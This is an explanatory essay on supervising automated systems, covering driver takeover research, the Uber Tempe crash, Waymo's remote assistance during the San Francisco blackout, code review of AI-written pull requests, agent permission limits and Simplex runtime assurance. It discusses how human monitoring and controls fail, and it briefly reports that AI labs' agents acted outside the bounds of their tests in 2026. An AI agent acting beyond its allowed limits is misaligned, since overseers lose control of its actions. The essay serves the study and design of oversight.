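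Timing under that definition ends before the last step. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (Li, Xuan and Li, 2023) followed drivers further, through reaction, control and recovery phases. The later phases can take longer than the first. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the button to take over the car and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of it. One driver needed 21.2 seconds for the second part alone. The two averages add up to about 7 seconds, the entire time budget in the roadworks example.

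### How long drivers need

The best-known meta-analysis of takeover times is by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), who collected 520 average times from 129 studies. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device, and when they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment. This effect of recent practice is a reason to distrust the mean, because a driver on an ordinary road may not have had a takeover request for months.

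The mean is also a poor basis for design. Liang and colleagues point out that the distribution has a long tail of slow drivers, so allowing only as much time as the average driver needs leaves many people without enough. They also found that results from real cars and simulators can differ substantially.

Drivers given less time to take over respond faster but drive worse, partly because they overreact. Researchers have often given distracted drivers 7 seconds, but some studies in the review found that drivers still had low situation awareness at that point. Recommended times range from 5 to 15 seconds.

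Liang and colleagues propose a simple formula instead:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

In the studies Liang and colleagues could use, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer implied by the recommended budgets was 6.00 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds. The total is rough because the studies judged success in different ways and because they had to use midpoints where a study reported only a range. A very long buffer does not help much, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm.

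It is difficult to predict whether a driver will take over successfully. A car can read useful signals, such as the direction of her gaze and the position of her hands. But *Highly automated driving*, a study of who collides after a takeover request, found that the main individual predictor of success was working memory, which a car cannot measure directly.

A time budget also assumes that the car detects when the driver must take over. When the automation doesn't detect its own failure, no request sounds, and the driver has only the time left after she notices the problem.

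### Losing attention and losing the picture

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know how long airborne radar crews could search for submarines before starting to miss them. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, one a second, and press a key whenever it made a double step. During a two-hour session they missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and about a quarter in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

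In 1995, See, Howe and colleagues pooled 42 vigilance studies and concluded that people's sensitivity falls over a session. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) dispute this because false alarms in these tests are often so rare that they have no room to fall further, which can make a shift in criterion look like a loss of sensitivity. If they are right, a tired watcher may see the signal about as well as before but need more evidence before reporting it.

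Complacency is a failure to check a machine often enough because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people a simulated cockpit in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. They had other work to do, so looking away from the gauges was partly a sensible use of their time. Complacency differs from automation bias, in which the supervisor sees the gauge but believes the machine anyway.

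A supervisor can also lose track of a task because she is no longer doing it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies experts' rules, gave help at levels ranging from none to full automation. When the system then failed, people who had been working with full automation took longer to make decisions themselves. They had perceived the facts about as well as the others but understood them less well, which Endsley and Kiris attributed to their having shifted from actively working through information to passively receiving it. In a takeover, this would lengthen the steps between seeing a problem and acting on it.

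Louw et al. (2016) tried to separate those steps. They disengaged 75 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car to different degrees, for example by covering the screen in heavy fog and giving them a visual task. When the drivers had to attend to a developing hazard, the groups looked in different places for less than a second, and they did not differ in how often they crashed. With only about 15 drivers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, it suggests that drivers return their eyes to the road faster than they complete the other steps.

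*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, found that people supervising the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than people driving by hand, and came closer in time to a collision. Most manual drivers responded before the hazards had fully developed. Unlike a manual driver, someone supervising a car has a reason to wait, because the car may be about to brake by itself, but waiting leaves her less time to act if it doesn't.

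### Crashing with eyes on the object

This waiting can end in a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Volvo researchers Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, a vehicle in front pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or garbage bag that the automation did not respond to. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

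The drivers had instructions about the system's limitations and their own responsibility. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but did not prevent the crashes. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers expected the car to deal with the object, and so did not understand that they had to act.

Later analysis of the drivers' responses supports this explanation. Drivers who crashed generally reacted later at every stage, from first looking surprised to steering and braking, and some never put their hands on the wheel. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not change how they responded. Every driver who crashed reported high trust in the system.

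With 76 drivers, the underlying crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. The setting may also have raised the rate, because people on a test track know that the organisers do not intend to harm them, and some may have thought it acceptable to drive over a bag. Even without a precise rate, the experiment shows that a company checking its supervisors' gaze and hands will miss people who are watching the hazard approach and waiting for the machine to respond.

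In related experiments, drivers had fewer crashes when the system explicitly prompted them to take over before the same kind of event. This works only if the system can detect that it is about to fail.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

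| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, outside the car's path | Car continued at 44 mph; the supervisor had just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | No response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | No response |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | No response |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | System planned to steer around it |
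| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | System recognised an emergency and held back its braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle | Supervisor looked up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounded and system planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Supervisor turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman early enough. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily into the car's path. It also had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its supervisors to expect such people and the supervisors said they encountered them routinely.

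Once the software detected the emergency, another design choice kept it from braking hard. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had the system suppress emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the supervisor took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

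The system did not sound an alert when the one-second suppression began, 1.2 seconds before impact. The supervisor heard one only 0.2 seconds before impact. Even the earlier alert would probably have come too late, since the average takeover in the meta-analysis takes 2.72 seconds, so the arrangement depended on her noticing the danger unaided.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other 3. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But a British research organisation re-created the crash on a closed course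 and found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

The supervisor's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, on which supervisors recorded unusual events, but the tablet's data showed she had not touched it.

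She had supervised the route 73 times, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times in all, which is the kind of repetition that makes complacency likely.

Uber at first put two people in each car. One watched the road, ready to take over, while the other made notes on a laptop about how the system behaved. In the autumn of 2017 the company replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that this allowed it to put more cars on the road. The change left the operator without a colleague who could also watch the road and who might have objected to the television show. It also gave her a reason to look away from the road, since she now had to use the tablet.

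Cameras in the cars recorded the supervisors, but managers seldom watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 supervisors who had broken the rule against using phones, and dismissed nine of them. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the woman in the Tempe car, who had received an award for her performance in late 2017.

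The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, because of her phone, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's actions and Arizona's lax regulation. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond.

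That calculation shows that a takeover was physically possible. An attentive supervisor might still have failed, since more than a quarter of the Volvo drivers hit an object they were looking at. But a person in the road is more alarming than a garbage bag, so the NTSB is probably right that attention would have made a large difference.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it monitored the supervisor more closely and also reduced the demands on her. It put two people in the car again and limited the car to 25 mph. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to her manager. Uber also ended the braking suppression and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

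### Who takes the blame

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year prosecutors charged the supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

Vasquez's position is an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can similarly protect the system and the company that built it by absorbing the blame, even though that person had only limited control.

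Much of the Tempe case fits this pattern. Only the operator was prosecuted, but Uber had decided that the car would not brake, that its built-in emergency system would be off and that one person would do two people's work. Uber had also given her a task that people are known to do badly.

The obvious objection is that Vasquez was at fault. Her employer had trained her to watch for pedestrians and prohibited phone use, and nothing about the automation made her stream a television show. Mackworth's participants lost concentration while trying to keep it, whereas Vasquez put her phone where she could see it before setting off.

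Elish's argument still holds, because it concerns how blame is divided and does not require the supervisor to be innocent. The conditions for effective supervision proposed by Sterz and colleagues include causal power and knowledge of the situation. Vasquez had the power to stop the car, but she chose to give up her knowledge of the road. She is therefore responsible for not looking, but Uber decided that nothing else would intervene if she failed to look, and she is not responsible for that decision.

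Civil courts routinely divide responsibility for damages. In August 2025, a Miami jury considered a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver of a Tesla, with its Autopilot assistance system on, had reached for a phone he had dropped. The jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Criminal courts don't divide blame by percentage, so they may be particularly likely to hold the person in the driver's seat responsible.

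### Driver assistance under investigation

The Tempe test had a paid supervisor, but millions of ordinary drivers now supervise Level 2 cars without the training or the employer, and the same problem has occurred. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to crashes in Florida in 2016 and in California in January 2018. In 2017, it had asked six manufacturers to find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. The *Preface to the Special Issue* of a journal on driver monitoring describes such crashes as history repeating itself after early warnings, and adds that drivers often misunderstand what these systems can do or are unsure which mode the car is in.

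Recent official investigations have focused on the cars. In January 2025 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, stepped up its investigation of about 129,000 Ford Mustang Mach-Es equipped with BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on motorways. Two fatal crashes into stationary vehicles at night had prompted the investigation. According to the regulator, Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary objects at speeds of 62 mph or more, to avoid false detections. Uber had suppressed its system's braking for the same reason. In both designs, the engineers reduced false alarms by relying on the driver to notice a type of hazard without a warning.

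In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, after reports of cars running red lights and driving into the wrong lane. The agency set out to assess, among other things, whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. This is a better question than whether the driver was paying attention, because if a car waits at a red light and then suddenly drives off, even a driver watching the light may have no more than a second or two to stop it.

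### Interrupting a coding agent

Developers who turn off approval prompts supervise their coding agents in much the same way, by watching the work and stopping it if it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does after each message from the user.

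Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users step in when they need to instead of reviewing each action. On this view the two trends are consistent. New users who are asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have little reason to interrupt it. Experienced users who no longer get these prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop it.

For the same reason, the increase in interruptions does not show that experienced users supervise better. Some of the added interruptions may replace refusals that the 5% figure did not count. People also interrupt agents for reasons other than faults, such as when the agent is slow or they already have what they need. Judging how well each group supervises requires knowing how many bad actions it had the chance to stop and how many it did stop, and the February figures include neither number.

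The comparison is also between different people. The automatic-approval figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also notes that Claude Code's default at the time was to ask for approval of each action, so part of the change may be users adjusting the product to preferences they already had.

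Interventions by Anthropic's own staff instead fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This might mean that the agent improved or that its supervisors became complacent, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

These users may not have lost much protection by giving up approval prompts, since testers in Anthropic's later experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Watching also lets a developer see a whole approach going wrong, which no single prompt would reveal. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, longer than the half hour in which Mackworth's observers were at their best. Few developers are likely to watch the screen for all of that time.

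Even a developer who watches the agent can only interrupt an action after it has started. If the agent is rewriting the wrong part of a program, she has several minutes to notice and can usually restore the old version. But if it deletes a folder that nobody has backed up, the command may finish before she has read it.

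## One supervisor for many systems

A developer can at least watch one coding agent work, but she cannot follow twenty at once, and nobody can follow a thousand driverless taxis. Companies that run many systems usually supervise by exception, which means the systems work alone and contact the supervisor only when they encounter a problem they cannot resolve.

Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, works this way. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its remote assistants answer specific questions from cars and do not continuously monitor any vehicle. A car sends a question when its software is uncertain, for example about whether it can drive around a lorry blocking its lane. The assistant gives advice, and the car's software decides whether to use it.

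The supervisor therefore sees only the cases that the machines send her. If a car misreads the road with high confidence, it sends no request for help and keeps driving with nobody watching it.

She may also give a wrong answer, because she has not been following the situation she joins. In February 2026 US senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff, and all of them assured him that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* casts doubt on this, citing a case in which federal investigators found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

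### How many machines one person can handle

The roboticists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple formula for fan-out, the number of machines one person can handle. It uses neglect time, which is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the supervisor takes to deal with a machine that needs attention.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

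Suppose each warehouse robot works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. While one robot works alone, the supervisor can help 10 ÷ 2 = 5 others, so she can handle six in all.

The supervisor can handle six robots only if they need her in perfect rotation, each one just as she finishes with the last. In practice, two will sometimes need her at once, and one will have to wait. She also needs time to switch between robots and work out what each was doing. Mary Cummings and colleagues, who studied people controlling several drones, added these delays to the interaction time. If each robot waits a minute for the supervisor and she needs another minute to understand its situation, the fan-out is 10 ÷ (2 + 1 + 1) + 1 = 3.5, so she can handle three robots instead of six.

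The formula also ignores whether her answers are any good. A supervisor who says yes to everything within five seconds has an excellent fan-out.

One person can supervise far fewer systems by watching them continuously than by answering their questions. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on driverless vehicles, summarizes a study by Bogg and Birrell of people who monitored automated vehicles remotely. They did best with five to seven vehicles and could cope with nine for a short time. With only three, they tended to micromanage, mistaking normal driving for a fault.

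### When requests arrive together

For a whole fleet, the workload is again requests per hour times the time each one takes. If 1,000 vehicles each ask for help once every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds, the fleet makes 500 requests an hour. Answering them takes 500 × 30 = 15,000 seconds of work, which keeps about four people busy. The fan-out formula gives almost the same answer, since 7,200 ÷ 30 + 1 = 241 vehicles per person, or about four people for the fleet.

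Four people would not be enough, though, because requests arrive at irregular intervals. Telephone engineers developed a formula for how many callers have to wait when calls arrive independently and at random. By that formula, with five people on duty, about 62% of the vehicles would wait, and the delay would average 22 seconds across all requests. With eight people, about 7% would wait, and the average delay would be under a second.

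So the company might reasonably decide that eight people are enough. But the calculation assumes that each vehicle's requests are independent of the others', and the same situation can cause many vehicles to request help if they run the same software in the same city.

If requests suddenly rise twentyfold to 10,000 an hour, answering them takes 300,000 seconds of work each hour, which requires about 83 people. The eight on duty can answer 16 requests a minute, while about 167 arrive.

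If each vehicle stops until it gets an answer, every vehicle in the queue is standing in the road. More than 800 of the 1,000 would be stopped within 15 minutes. The number would level off at about 900, because waiting vehicles do not send new requests. On average, each vehicle would drive for 6 minutes and then wait for most of an hour.

Adding a few more people would hardly help. With 16 on duty, about 800 vehicles would still be stopped.

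### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car may occasionally ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is making the safest choice, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the outage.

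The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but the confirmation requests came in a spike and created a backlog. Waymo acknowledged that slow responses had in some cases added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

On 2 March 2026, city supervisors held a hearing about the blackout. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, later reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. The Assembly Committee on Transportation instead counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, which could include several stops by the same car. The committee's version is more plausible, since Fortune reported at the time that Waymo operated hundreds of cars in the city.

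In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The backlog also affected people trying to get the cars moved. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. City dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally.

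Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the company should have done this as soon as its cars began having trouble. He called the episode an "operational management failure" and thought the cars' software had not failed. Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

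Koopman's criticism is fair. Each request was sensible on its own, but together the cars sent more than the team could answer in time. Suspending the service earlier would have kept some cars from joining the queue, although those already on the road would still have needed help.

The order in which assistants answered requests may also have affected the delays. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. He noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers the oldest request first may then clear a car to move while another robotaxi still blocks it.

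Waymo has since made changes that affect the number of requests and how it handles them. It is giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they cross dark junctions more decisively. At the hearing it also described a triage system for urgent problems and more training for hotline staff.

The first change means less supervision. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. The change may well be right, because if assistants almost always confirmed what the car was about to do, the checks took a lot of effort and prevented little. But Waymo has not published how often assistants told a car not to go. The change also does little to help in an emergency that raises different questions, such as Koopman's earthquake.

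### How many people should be on duty

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. If every vehicle were on the road at once, the assistants could give each one at most 84 seconds of attention an hour.

Whether 84 seconds is enough depends on how often the cars need help and how long each response takes. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene. At the March hearing, Waymo also declined to say how many remote staff it has per car in operation, or when it would increase capacity.

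California's legislature considered requiring a fixed ratio of remote workers to vehicles. An early version of *SB 1246* required one worker for every three passenger vehicles, and a later version required one for every five. At the later ratio, a fleet the size of Waymo's would have needed 600 remote workers. An industry association argued that lawmakers should wait to see how new state regulations worked. The Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that a fixed ratio ignores how many requests the vehicles make per hour, trip or mile.

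That objection is sound for ordinary days. In the imaginary fleet of 1,000 vehicles, a one-to-five ratio would put 200 people on duty to do the work of four. But it would also cover the twentyfold surge, which would require 83 people. The committee cited Bogg and Birrell's finding when discussing the ratio, but the finding does not settle the matter because their participants were monitoring vehicles, while Waymo's assistants answer requests.

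By July the bill no longer included the ratio. The version analysed in the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) instead required enough staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents. That is closer to what matters, but to plan for it a company must decide how large a surge in calls and incidents to prepare for.

The bill became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect in July 2028. According to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), manufacturers must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. Communications capacity is sensible to measure, but it does not guarantee enough people to answer.

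Manufacturers must also notify local authorities immediately of a fleetwide emergency or system failure that may create a traffic hazard or impede an emergency response. An earlier draft required notice of any event that could affect "multiple" vehicles. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance warned that this could overload emergency officials with notices about minor incidents.

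California regulations adopted in April 2026 cover part of the problem. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order. These limits protect emergency services but don't set a deadline for responding to requests from a company's own cars.

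The regulations will at least produce better evidence. Companies must now report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to drive it away, in person or remotely. They must also state in each report whether several of their vehicles were stuck at the same time, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). That should help regulators distinguish isolated breakdowns from surges.

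### Reviewing more code than people can read

Software companies have a similar problem with AI-written code. Developers submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which colleagues normally review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

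The company nearly doubled its output, but only in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with enough activity to analyse, average pull requests per month rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI's exact contribution is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it. The study's main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46.

Total volume grew faster, to 3.1 times its earlier level, because more people were also submitting code. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to deal with. Review changed as a result:

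| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

When remote assistants fall behind, the delay is visible because the cars stop, but code reviewers can keep up by reading less closely. The typical reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while the number of pull requests she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may read carefully and have no comments, but they probably did not find the time to read twice as much code with the same care.

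The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. If 11% had no human review before and 32% of a total 3.1 times as large had none afterwards, the number without human review rose about ninefold. The backlog still caused some delay. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

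Reviewing less is tempting because it increases fan-out, the number of systems one person can supervise. Suppose an agent works for 40 minutes and produces a change that takes 20 minutes to review properly. A developer can supervise three such agents. If she skims each change in two minutes, she can supervise 21, and she will look much more productive by any count of finished work.

Automated reviewers do not necessarily reduce people's workload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after open-source projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, which was meant to save people's time, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Contributors seem to have responded to the tool by submitting more.

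Some AI companies expect people to supervise far more systems at once. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, describing a stage at which "hundreds to thousands of agents run" and people "monitor by exception". He placed Anthropic one step short of it. Bodkin and colleagues also analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that human reviewers left fewer comments per line as the amount of code grew. The rate was far lower still for code from automated accounts that submit the work of a fleet of agents.

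### Whether flat revert rates show adequate review

At the company studied by He and colleagues, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble, so reverts should have become more common if weaker review had let much more bad code through. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there.

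The share of pull requests that people merged also stayed roughly flat, but this is weak evidence that the code was as good as before, because reviewers may have become more lenient.

The revert rate is more informative because it depends on what happens after approval. He et al. treat it as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but they do not claim it rules out a slower decline.

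A faulty change can't be reverted until someone notices the fault. If a page no longer loads, someone will probably revert the change quickly. But a security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that nobody understands may only cause trouble when someone needs to change it. People who review less closely are also less likely to notice such problems later, so weaker review could lead to fewer reverts even as faults increase.

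Developers can also repair a fault without reverting anything. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold by the researchers' estimate, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The extra fixes might have dealt with old faults that developers finally had time for or with new ones in the AI-written code, but the company's data cannot show which.

Another, more favourable explanation for a flat revert rate is that the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch. Or perhaps human review had never prevented many reverts, so losing some of it made little difference. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how many faults there were, but the revert rate counts only those that somebody found and chose to undo.

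Even if faulty changes got past review at the same rate per pull request as before, 3.1 times as many pull requests would mean about 3.1 times as many faulty changes reaching the product.

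## Limits and fallbacks set before operation

A company that cannot review every output can still decide in advance what its systems are able to do. Operating limits are the conditions and permissions within which a system may act, and they cover outputs that nobody will ever look at. Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that issues refunds. The shop could limit it in several ways:

- The agent works only on orders from one country, and stops if the payment records are out of date.
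- Its permission scope, meaning what its account can do, includes reading orders but not opening card details.
- It can refund at most $100 at a time and 20 orders an hour.
- It can never send money to a card other than the one that paid.
- Each refund waits an hour before the money leaves, so that someone can cancel it.

The spending and rate limits cap the possible loss. If someone checks the accounts every eight hours, the agent can pay out at most $100 × 20 refunds per hour × 8 hours = $16,000 between checks. The shop can calculate this maximum without reviewing any refunds or understanding how the agent decides. But all 160 refunds could be wrong and still be within the limits, and ten agents with separate allowances could lose $160,000 in the same period. Tighter limits would reduce the possible loss but send more genuine refunds to a person.

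*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes permission scopes for coding agents on shared scientific computers. Each agent runs under the identity of the researcher it works for and has only her privileges, and she can require it to ask before it changes anything. This protects other users and lets the facility trace every action to a person. It protects the researcher less well, since her privileges normally include deleting her own data. The evidence comes from case studies in which the controls worked as designed, and it doesn't show how much harm they prevent.

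In 2026, AI laboratories' agents acted outside the bounds of their tests, so something independent of the agent has to enforce its limits. In the shop's case, the payment system should reject the twenty-first refund regardless of the agent's instructions.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers who build aircraft and robots use a stricter method called runtime assurance, which checks a controller's commands as the machine runs and replaces the unsafe ones. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains its best-known form, the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, perhaps a neural network, does the job well, but nobody can prove that it is safe. A monitor switches between it and a backup controller, which does something much simpler that engineers can verify, such as braking hard.

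The monitor goes through the same steps many times a second:

1. It receives the command that the advanced controller proposes.
2. It predicts the state the machine would be in after carrying out that command.
3. It checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state.
4. If so, it lets the command through. Otherwise, it hands control to the backup immediately.

Checking only that the next state is not a crash would be too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop. The monitor therefore uses a smaller set of states, S, from which the backup can keep the machine in S for good. If x is the current state, u is the proposed command and F(x, u) is the predicted next state, the rule is:

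use u if F(x, u) is in S; otherwise use the backup's command

A machine that starts in S will then stay there, whatever the advanced controller proposes, because either the monitor has checked that the next state is in S or the backup takes over in a state it can handle.

For a car driving towards a wall, S contains the states in which it has room to stop. If the wall is d metres away, the car's speed is v metres a second and its brakes take a metres a second off that speed every second, the condition is:

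d ≥ v² ÷ 2a

Suppose the car is 28 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), and a is 8. It needs 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres to stop. The advanced controller proposes accelerating by 2 metres a second each second, and the monitor checks every tenth of a second. After the first step, the car would be 26.0 metres away at 20.2 metres a second and would need 25.5 metres to stop, so the monitor allows it. After a second step, the car would be 24.0 metres away and would need 26.0 metres to stop. The monitor blocks that step and brakes, and the car stops about half a metre from the wall.

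If the road is wet and the brakes are only half as strong, the car needs 51 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 50 km/h. The monitor followed its rule correctly, but its value for the deceleration a was too high. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails when the real machine differs too much from the model. Designers can assume the road is always wet, but then the car will start braking twice as far from the wall even on dry days.

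*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for mobile robots that gives the advanced controller more freedom. The monitor works out the safe region for the current conditions and can choose between several backups. In their tests, the robots stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

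Simplex is useful for supervision when people can't fully check the advanced controller, because the proof doesn't depend on how that controller works. Nobody has to understand the controller, and engineers can replace it without repeating the proof. People do their part of the supervision beforehand, by deciding what counts as unsafe, what the backup does and how much margin it needs.

Even the backup may not need to be proven safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the backup's plans during operation. If a new plan fails the check, the machine can follow the last one that passed.

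*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original architecture protects only against faults in the advanced controller, so it would not help if the monitor's own computer crashed. The architecture also needs a definition of safety that a computer can calculate, such as distance from a wall, and there is no similar formula for whether a medical summary is safe to follow.

### Pulling up an F-16

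Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system on F-16 fighter jets, applies the same idea with a human pilot in place of the advanced controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, understood the danger and told him three times over the radio to recover, but had no control over the jet.

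The student would have died in less than four seconds, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force's magazine. Even a pilot who was awake would have had very little time to react. Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright, pulled it into a climb at five times the force of gravity and then returned control to him.

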